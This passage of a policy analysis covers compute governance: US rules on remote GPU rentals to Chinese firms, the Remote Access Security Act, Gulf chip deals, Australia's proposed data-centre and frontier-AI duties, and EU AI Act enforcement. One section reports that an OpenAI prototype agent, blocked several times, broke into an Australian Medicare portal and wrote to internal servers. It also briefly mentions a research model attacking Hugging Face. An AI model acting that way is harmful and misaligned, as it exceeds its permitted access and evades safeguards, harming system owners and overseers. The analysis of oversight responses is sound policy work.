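Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have a combined TPP of about 16 million, so the rental needs a licence. Using a local intermediary would not necessarily avoid this requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Before selling to the data centre, a supplier must ask how the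 centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation.

The rule also covers chips that arrived legally before November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), existing data centres with Chinese customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Data centres that provide computing only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt if BIS receives a report. Other operators that ignore the deadline risk losing future supplies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since US inspectors have no right of entry in Malaysia, this threat may matter more to an operator there than a fine.

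Anyone sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

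It is unclear whether Commerce had the power to make all of these changes. Its regulations already treat a change in how an exported item is used as a transfer within a foreign country, which the 2018 act lets it control. On that view, it is regulating the chip rather than the service. However, as WilmerHale points out, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The rule also does not identify the ban that the 90-day licences would lift. Commerce's argument seems stronger for new shipments, many of which have long needed its approval, than for a chip whose owner has taken on another customer.

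BIS also claims that some rentals were illegal before November. Its October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this always included chips in a data centre that rents more than half of its computing power to such a company. But Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) notes that when BIS issued the rule, it also asked the public how it should deal with IaaS. This suggests BIS did not think the rule had settled the question. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that BIS is applying its new interpretation retroactively.

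Some companies are acting before a court rules. Nvidia, for example, has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would settle much of the dispute by adding "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 act. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access in several parts:

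- The access must be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". A provider could therefore break the rules by failing to check a customer properly. The bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases, so mere carelessness would normally lead to civil penalties.
- It must be to "an item subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". This covers software and technology as well as chips, and possibly AI models.
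- It must be "by a foreign person". In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said this meant people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text has no such limit and would apply equally to a French or Japanese company.
- The user must connect through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The item itself can be in the United States, so Commerce could regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Texas. The November rule applies to chips in foreign data centres.
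- The secretary of commerce must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The last part gives the secretary a great deal of discretion because "could" requires only a possibility, even if "serious" sounds demanding. It is also unclear from the text whether the secretary must assess each customer or can make one finding for a whole class, such as all Chinese companies renting more than 750 H100s.

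Other clauses let Commerce require licences for remote access, investigate it and impose penalties. They cover both providers and users. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk behind any planned regulation, its method and its economic effects, but would not need their approval. The act would not give cloud providers detailed instructions, because Commerce would still have to decide which rentals needed a licence.

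The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers foreign governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only items on Commerce's list of controlled goods and technologies. It also covers only IaaS, which has led to a dispute about other kinds of cloud service.

The Senate bill would cover infrastructure as a service (IaaS), such as when a Chinese developer rents 5,000 chips and installs its own training software. It would not cover platform as a service (PaaS), such as when the developer uploads its data to a platform that manages the training on the same chips. IAPS recommends adding PaaS because the developer could train the same model either way.

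The House text also appears to cover software as a service (SaaS), meaning ready-made applications, such as chatbots, that customers use over the internet. IAPS points out that Commerce would then have clear authority over who can use American AI models, and warns that Congress should limit that authority. Clear authority could prevent another dispute like the one over Anthropic's letter, but it would also give the government power over millions of ordinary users.

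The Senate had not passed RASA by mid-November 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Senator Dave McCormick, who backs these provisions, is also a sponsor of S. 3519, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It is unclear how closely the provisions match S. 3519.

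As of 4 December, the final defence bill had not yet appeared. Congress has passed such a bill every year for decades, so restrictions on remote access have a good chance of becoming law even if RASA does not. RASA will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. RASA's supporters would have to introduce it again, but the large majority in the House suggests this would not be difficult.

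### Conditions in chip licences and Gulf agreements

Commerce can also restrict remote use through the licence for a particular sale. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must check who its customers are, so that prohibited companies cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. For each product, the seller can ship to China and Macau at most half the number it ships to American customers.

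These conditions bind only sellers and buyers who use the licences. According to Eastland, Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could export there under licence. The screening conditions will therefore have little effect on new H200 sales unless Nvidia starts selling the chip to China again.

The agreements with Gulf states are harder to assess because the governments have published few of the terms. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology, as part of a deal that accompanied plans for the Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed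 company, allowing each to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips or their equivalent. The department said both companies would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish a detailed list.

Critics doubt that the safeguards are strong enough. In the House debate on RASA, Representative Gabe Amo accused the president of loosening controls on sales to both countries without regard for national security. The November rule adds a public requirement that a data centre in either country get a licence before providing Chinese companies with more than 750 H100s' worth of computing power. Holland & Knight reports that chips going to the Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions between preapproved entities. Many future deliveries therefore still need American permission, which gives Washington a way to punish an operator that fails to screen its customers.

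### Whether these laws could require safety evaluations

None of these instruments makes access to compute depend on a safety evaluation of the customer's model, at least in its published terms. The table shows what each requires and whether the government could probably add that condition.

| Instrument | Identification | Denial of access | Safety evaluation | Could one lawfully be added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
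| Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal | Foreign customers | Possible for named customers or countries | None | Perhaps, for foreign customers and cyber risks |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners | None | Only a duty to report results | Doubtful without a new law |
| SB 1047's cluster clause | Customers with enough compute to train a covered model | Operators needed a way to shut customers down | None in this clause | Yes, by the state legislature |
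| AI Diffusion Rule | Users of approved data centres | Through licences and import limits | None | Probably, as a licence condition |
| May 2025 guidance | Advised checks | Only under existing bans | None | Not through guidance alone |
| China chip licences | Remote users | Prohibited users | None | Probably, as a licence condition |
| Gulf chip approvals | Terms largely unpublished | Sales need approval | None made public | Probably, as a condition of approval |
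| November 2026 rule | Customers and their owners | Rentals above the limit without a licence | None | Probably, as a licence condition |
| RASA | If Commerce requires it | If Commerce requires a licence | None | Probably, for foreign users |

Executive Orders 13984 and 14110 rest on different powers. Executive Order 13984 uses emergency powers over foreign economic transactions, based on the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The Commerce Department might be able to use that emergency to justify testing a foreign customer's model for hacking skills, but it would struggle to justify tests for biological risks or any testing of an American customer's model. Executive Order 14110 relied on a power to collect information, which a government can use to demand existing test results, but not so easily to order new tests or prevent a model's release.

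Export licences offer a better legal basis, because Commerce often attaches conditions to them. The China policy already makes outside testing a condition of sale, although the laboratories test chips, not models. Commerce would have to connect a model evaluation to national security or foreign policy, which would not be difficult for some models. The dangers Baumgartner wanted RASA to address included training AI to carry out automated cyberattacks or escape human oversight.

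Commerce could, for example, approve a shipment of chips to Stargate UAE only if CAISI evaluated each frontier model before it ran there. OpenAI would then have to cooperate to use those chips. It could still run an untested model at Abilene, where it needs no export licence for its own use. Commerce could add pressure with an "is informed" letter requiring OpenAI to get a licence before sending the model abroad, and could grant that licence after a test. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to make evaluation compulsory for models that American companies train and use in the United States.

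## Licences and conditions set by host countries

A country that makes no advanced chips can still set terms for the data centres on its land. Australia is the clearest case, because its government is preparing a single set of AI standards covering data centres, companies that train models in the country and companies that only offer models there. These standards were not law in early December 2026, and the government did not expect to put them to Parliament until 2027.

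### From expectations to a draft standard

In March 2026 the Australian government published its expectations of companies that build data centres and AI infrastructure, covering sustainability, security and benefits to the community. According to Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Power Points*, these were only guidance, so a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

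On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that mandatory standards would follow. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised that large data centres would have a legal duty to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, cut their consumption when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. The ministers also set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department. They mentioned safety requirements without describing them. Mansour and colleagues noted the next day that the government had not decided what counted as a large data centre, or whether the new office would write the rules, enforce them or only coordinate other departments.

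More detail came in a public consultation that ran from 18 September to 9 October. *Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), treats large data centres and AI training separately.

The Australian government proposed three tiers of requirements for data centres, based on the capacity of each site's grid connection, according to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026). Sites below 30 megawatts would be exempt. Those between 30 and 100 megawatts would have to meet baseline standards that the government had not yet written. The full requirements would apply above 100 megawatts, or when a company's sites together reached 150 megawatts, so a company could not avoid them by building two 80-megawatt data centres.

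Operators in the top tier would have to bring about enough new renewable generation to offset all the electricity they used. A site that drew a constant 100 megawatts would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much as a 290-megawatt wind farm produces at an average of 35 per cent of its capacity. Operators would also have to limit their consumption at peak times, avoid raising network costs for other users, choose efficient cooling, use recycled or non-potable water, consult local residents and First Nations peoples, and support workforce training. These rules respond to rising demand for electricity. Australia's energy market operator expects data centres in the main electricity market to use 34 terawatt-hours in 2035–36, up from 5 in 2025–26, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). But an operator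 could meet all these requirements without knowing anything about the models its customers ran.

The conditions for AI training were much vaguer. Mondaq reports that developers authorised to train frontier models at large scale in Australia could have to meet minimum expectations on safety and security and report certain incidents to the authorities. The government was still asking what information developers should provide and how the conditions could keep up with the technology, although International Business Times Australia describes these duties as if they were settled. The official notice of the consultation, PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), lists topics such as energy, water, siting and skills, but not model safety.

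If the training conditions used the same tiers as the data-centre rules, they would miss some large training runs. Suppose a site had a 29-megawatt connection, just below the lowest tier, and used 24 megawatts for computing hardware as efficient as Abilene's. It would have the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days and 10²⁶ in just over three months. The government would therefore need a separate threshold for training, based on compute or what the model can do.

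The government also has to decide how to treat projects already under way. Several large data centres now seeking approval could come under the standards before they open, and the government could require their developers to submit compliance plans during construction. It has more bargaining power over these companies now than before they chose a site, but they have not yet spent most of their money and could still cancel.

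### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, three months before the consultation, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The model was a prototype still in training, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The website's software blocked the agent several times before it found a way in. The agent could then read non-public files and write data to an internal server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, though investigators have found no sign so far that it took personal information. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories.

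OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, in an email to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The public found out late that month. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News, says OpenAI apologised for taking several months to identify the problem and inform the government. Part of the delay therefore came before the company understood what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline that started on discovery would not have shortened that part. OpenAI would also have needed better monitoring.

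Neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have named the data centre where the agent was running. It was probably outside Australia. The Carnegie Endowment found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, and the large data centre near Sydney that OpenAI is involved in is still under construction. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 and Astra in Texas, but the prototype may have run elsewhere.

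If the machines were abroad, no condition on Australian data centres could have stopped the agent. It reached the Medicare portal over the internet, as any foreign visitor would. The Australian government could have protected the portal itself, which was old. The Department of Home Affairs has since ordered a review of all government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents might exploit.

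A hosting condition might have helped if OpenAI had been training the model in Sydney, depending on what the condition required. A duty to reduce water use would have made no difference. The building's operator could hardly have recognised the attack from chip readings. A duty on OpenAI to isolate and monitor its training runs could have prevented or shortened the intrusion. Australian inspectors could also have entered the site and demanded the records, but only after someone had noticed a reason to investigate.

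Australia could also try to use the Sydney project to influence what OpenAI does elsewhere. As a condition of approval, the government could demand that OpenAI keep its training runs secure in every country and promptly report any that affect Australian systems. OpenAI might agree to get the data centre. But Australia would struggle to check a training run in Texas, and might learn of a violation only after another attack.

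A rapid review of the incident by several government agencies, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, produced 18 recommendations. One was to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting cyber incidents caused by AI agents and other misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). Another was to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the offence would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In principle, it would apply wherever the developer's computers were.

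The government accepted all 18 recommendations but has not released the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The police did not open an investigation, saying nobody had formally reported a crime and they saw no need for further action. Albanese described the direct effects as minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

### The proposals of October and November

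On 8 October Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, explained how the Australian government wanted to regulate the most capable models. According to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), it would set a standard for how companies find, test, report and manage risks, instead of listing specific technical dangers. Charlton compared this to workplace safety and banking supervision. He argued that voluntary codes are too weak when companies are competing, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models.

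A process standard should need fewer amendments than a law that names a particular test. But a company can have a sensible process and still make bad decisions, as OpenAI did when it let a test run continue despite a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. An Australian regulator would have to examine both whether companies had a system for producing such warnings and how they responded to them.

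*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses of Australia's Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on AI on 20 August. On 12 October its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, sent early advice to the Prime Minister. They recommended that independent experts audit the safety of frontier developers, with access to the companies' systems, and report risks to the government. Companies whose models or agents were used in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. Companies that trained frontier models in Australia would also have to give early access to new models to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency.

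The government adopted much of this advice on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties that frontier AI companies would have:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
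- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia", whether or not they have a data centre there. A new regulator, helped by the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce them with "significant penalties". The ministers did not announce a power to exclude a company from the country, so the duties would not amount to a licence to operate. They also did not say that a model must pass its evaluation, so a developer could apparently release a model that did badly, unless the duty to manage serious risks prevented this.

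Much of this depends on definitions that do not exist yet. The Australian government has described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. Piper Alderman points out that the legal test could use compute, capability, revenue or something else, and that terms such as "serious risk" and "incident" are also undefined. It is also unclear what counts as operating in Australia. A developer with an office in Sydney would presumably qualify, but a foreign company that Australians use only online might not.

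The committee published its final report, with 46 recommendations, at the end of November. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes how the committee wanted independent evaluation to work and reports a new proposal for an AI infrastructure licence. The table shows who would have each duty. None of these duties was law in early December.

| Who would have the duty | Proposed duty | Who proposed it |
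|---|---|---|
| Operators of large data centres | New renewable power, limits at peak times, efficient water use, consultation and training | Government, July and September |
| Operators of large data centres (details open) | An infrastructure licence, and perhaps some computing capacity set aside for public use | Committee, November |
| Companies training frontier models in Australia | Minimum safety and security expectations and incident reports | Government, as an idea for consultation in September |
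| Companies training frontier models in Australia | Early access for the Signals Directorate | Committee, October |
| Companies training models in Australia | Accountability for training data and payment for creative work | Committee, November |
| Frontier companies operating in Australia | The six duties announced on 10 November | Government, November |
| Frontier companies, including those training offshore | Independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees | Committee, November |

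### Early access and evaluators inside companies

Early access could help the Signals Directorate prepare for a new model. With a month's access before release, for example, it could test which government websites the model could break into and have them repaired. The committee recommended in its final report that Australian agencies get early access where frontier training takes place in the country. This would not give them the power to stop a release. It is also unclear how early the access would begin, or whether the agencies would receive the weights or only send requests to the developer's computers.

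Early access to a finished model would not have prevented the Medicare incident, because the agent acted during training. The directorate would have needed access to unfinished models, or at least to the developer's records. Developers might strongly resist this, since the directorate also carries out offensive cyber operations and could use a model that is good at hacking for its own purposes.

The committee's plan for evaluators goes further into the development process, because it wants them to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. Evaluators who are there every day could read the alerts from a training run, ask engineers why they had ignored one, and notice when staff started to use an unfinished model, whereas those who arrive just before release have to rely on what the company submits. Of the proposals, this one seems best suited to the kind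 of failure behind the Medicare incident. It would also be the most intrusive, and its value would depend on whether the evaluators could report to the government without the company's permission.

Most frontier developers are based outside Australia, so the committee suggested that those training models offshore could instead meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and the American institute, CAISI, evaluated it there, Australia could accept that evaluation instead of sending its own staff. This would save money and spare OpenAI a second set of tests.

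The American and British institutes may not have enough access to models themselves. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and Britain's institute temporarily lost access to new American models in September. An Australian duty that relied on either institute could fail for reasons unrelated to the developer or the Australian government. The institutes would also need permission to share confidential results with Australia. If they shared only a short summary, the Australian regulator would have to trust a judgment it could not check.

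Information Age reports that Australia's institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified staff would come from and wants the government to set requirements for their skills.

Companies may also report less if they expect every report to lead to a fine. The committee therefore recommended wider "limited-use" protections. For example, if a developer reported, as the law required, that an agent had entered a hospital's network, regulators could not use that report to penalise the company. They could still investigate and impose a penalty based on evidence from the hospital's own records. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not mention them when it announced the six duties.

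### A licence for the building

Recommendation 25 of the committee's final report proposes a licensing framework to enforce the infrastructure standards at large data centres and similar sites. The standards would cover power, water and location. According to Piper Alderman, the committee left open who would need a licence, who would issue it and how it would fit with the planning approvals that states and local councils already give.

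As the committee describes it, the licence would set energy and water standards for a data centre but would not regulate the models inside it. An operator that met those standards could host an untested model. If a site lost its licence for using too much water, even a developer with an excellent evaluation could not train there. The new AI safety regulator would enforce separate safety duties against the developer.

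Parliament could link the building licence to the safety duties, for instance by requiring licensed data centres to train or run only frontier models whose developers comply with those duties. If OpenAI then failed to report an incident, the regulator could order a licensed site to stop OpenAI's training runs. The committee did not recommend such a condition.

The effect of such a condition would depend on who held the licence. At Abilene, Crusoe developed and operates the first buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If only the building operator at a similar site in Australia needed a licence, the regulator could threaten the power and cooling, which would affect every customer on the site. Licensing the owner of the chips would be more precise, because the owner could suspend a single account. The distinction would not matter at the many sites where one company operates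 the buildings and owns the chips.

Australia already has a less ambitious kind of infrastructure regulation. Operators of certain critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents, manage security risks and give the government information about their assets, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. These duties are designed to protect the infrastructure from attackers, not to protect outsiders from an AI model running on it.

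### What Australia would gain from local training

The Australian government hopes companies will train frontier models in the country, partly because it thinks this would give it more "access and influence". Ayres, the industry minister, has similarly claimed that investment in local hosting lets Australia "better shape safety". The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* argues that AI companies with a substantial presence in Australia would have stronger incentives to work with the country's safety institute.

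A developer with staff and equipment in Sydney gives Australia some leverage, because officials can question the staff and the developer does not want to lose the equipment. The type of work also matters. In *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, Walker (2026) interviewed Janet Egan, who co-wrote the 2023 know-your-customer proposal, about why training compute would give Australia more leverage than inference compute. A host can interrupt a training run, but it cannot withdraw a finished model that also runs elsewhere.

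But training is usually easier to move than inference, and Australia does not yet host any frontier training that it could threaten to interrupt. A developer that objects to giving the Signals Directorate early access can train in another country and still sell its model to Australians. The six duties announced in November avoid this problem because they would apply to any developer operating in Australia, wherever it trains. The government wants to attract training, but the early-access condition discourages it unless Australia offers something in return, such as faster approval or cheap renewable power.

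Safety also competes with other demands on the same companies. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes that Australia make American data-centre construction conditional on a promise that Australians will have access to frontier models for inference. The committee wants the government to consider reserving part of the computing capacity of significant projects for public-interest uses. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* calls for an annual levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud companies and data-centre operators. Writers and musicians want payment when developers train on their work.

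Each demand may be reasonable, but a developer will weigh them together against the option of going elsewhere. If the government used most of its bargaining power to obtain renewable energy and reserved computing capacity, it might have to settle for a weaker evaluation. Albanese seems aware of the risk of demanding too much. He said in July that trying to legislate for every possible danger could mean Australia missed out on the investment altogether.

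### Singapore, India, Britain and a proposed American halt

Other host countries regulate data centres mainly because so many services depend on them. Singapore planned a Digital Infrastructure Act after an outage in October 2023, when a cooling fault at a data centre disrupted two banks, DBS and Citibank, and customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. The government wanted major cloud companies and data-centre operators to meet resilience and security standards, and in 2025 it issued voluntary guidelines on the same subjects. It is uncertain whether the Digital Infrastructure Bill has become law. Rules of this kind would apply the same standards whether the servers ran a bank's website or an untested AI model.

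India has relied on voluntary standards and on its power as a customer. Cloud companies that want government contracts must go through an audit and keep government data in the country, but companies that do not want these contracts can ignore the requirements. A government could use the same method for AI safety by buying computing only from providers that host evaluated models, but this would have little effect on a frontier developer that earned most of its money from private customers abroad.

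Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This made them a priority for government support during emergencies such as cyberattacks, but did not itself put new duties on their operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Australia's proposed standards would start at 30 megawatts. A 1-megawatt threshold makes sense for a law about resilience, since a small data centre can be essential to a hospital, but most of the sites the bill covers would be far too small to train a frontier model.

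These British duties could still help with AI safety in one respect, because an operator with good security is less likely to let a thief copy a developer's weights. But the duties would not require the operator to find out what the model could do, and if the model attacked someone else's website, that might not count as a reportable incident at the data centre.

In March 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards, including laws to make AI safe. Congress has not passed the bill. Data centres have still become an important political issue, and Information Age reports that some people saw the midterm elections of November 2026 as a kind of referendum on them and on AI regulation.

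A halt of this sort would put pressure on Congress and the AI industry as a whole. A developer could not end it by submitting its own model for evaluation, so even a company that wanted to comply would have to wait for a new law. The halt would not affect existing sites such as Abilene, where developers could continue to train models and make them more capable through better algorithms on the same chips. It would slow the growth of computing capacity, and some companies would probably respond by building more of their data centres abroad.

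## Rules that attach to the product instead of the place it runs

A developer can escape a hosting condition by moving its computers. It cannot escape in this way if the duty depends on something other than location, as with Australia's proposed duties on frontier companies operating there. A government could require an evaluation on three such grounds:

- A company offers a model or AI service to people in the country. A foreign carmaker has to meet local crash standards for the same reason.
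- A company wants to sell to the government, which can put an evaluation in the contract.
- A company develops a model above a compute threshold. The duty applies because the company made the model, even if it never sells it.

The first ground also changes the developer's calculation. In the earlier example, an evaluation cost $20 million, running the system elsewhere cost an extra $5 million, and the local business was worth $50 million. If a hosting condition is the only rule, the developer can spend the $5 million and keep its customers. A rule on sales applies wherever the computers are, so the developer has to choose between paying $20 million for the evaluation and losing business worth $50 million, and it will comply. In a country where it earned only $8 million, it would probably stop selling. Market rules therefore work best in places with many rich customers, such as the European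 Union.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the scope clause. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that generate language.

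The Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

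*Article 52* in the same edition requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A frontier training run can go far past the threshold in that time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, and almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP two weeks later. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers have to reserve their chips in advance, so they should usually know before training starts that they will cross the threshold. If a developer did not notify the Commission, a cloud provider's records could help to estimate the compute.

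The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

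A developer that rents its computers needs the host's help to meet the last duty. OpenAI cannot secure the buildings at Abilene by itself, so its contracts would need to include security commitments from Oracle and Crusoe.

The Act lets developers release these models without prior approval, after choosing and running their own tests within the legal standard. It also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so the Act might not have attached any duties to it.

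### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). OpenAI placed Astra on the EU market in September 2026, so the company has had to comply from the start.

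The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to show compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which might follow an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. *Article 92* requires the developer or its representative to provide access, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. Access may include the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may go as far as the access employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record the tests, which makes it harder to train a later version to pass them.

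This is far more access than government testers can demand in Britain or the United States, where testing is voluntary. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. That could exclude some of the people with the most practical experience of frontier models.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To order them, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so an alarming test result would not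 be enough on its own. But the Commission could use the result to argue that the developer had failed to reduce a systemic risk.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing an evaluation to save €20 million would not be worth that risk unless the developer expected to escape punishment. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

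The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its page of answers for companies. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

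### Where the EU needs help

When a model runs in Texas, the Commission can act against its developer, but Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act do not let it order a hosting company such as Oracle to switch off the machines. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act has importer and distributor categories for AI systems (products built around a model, such as chatbots) but not for general-purpose models. It would therefore be hard to use the importer and distributor rules to make a platform such as Amazon's Bedrock check a model before offering it to customers.

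The Commission can more easily enforce its decisions against a developer with European staff, bank accounts and customers. If a developer with no presence in the EU puts a model online and ignores the Commission's letters, the Commission could impose a fine but might never collect it, and would need other companies or governments to cut off access. A recall would also have little effect on an open-weight model.

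The Commission has more power over some AI systems than over the models inside them. Amendments passed in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities normally remain responsible for a system like a bank's chatbot built on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect the systems it oversees remotely or on site, with help from national authorities. An inspector in Frankfurt could have the backing of the German authorities, but in Abilene the AI Office would need cooperation from the company or the United States.

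The amendments also require the AI Office to arrange for an approved testing body to assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, at the developer's expense. This applies only to systems that already need an outside assessment under the Act, mainly some biometric systems such as facial recognition, so it does not make the AI Office a licensing authority for frontier models. The main high-risk rules do not begin until December 2027.

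### The proposed European cloud law

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a law about where European governments buy their computing. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce the EU's dependence on foreign providers, three of which control more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of "sovereignty", as described in Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*:

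| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays on infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | The service shows independence from non-EU countries and discloses its software suppliers |
| 3 | Owners in the EU control the service, with some exceptions, and staff meet citizenship criteria |
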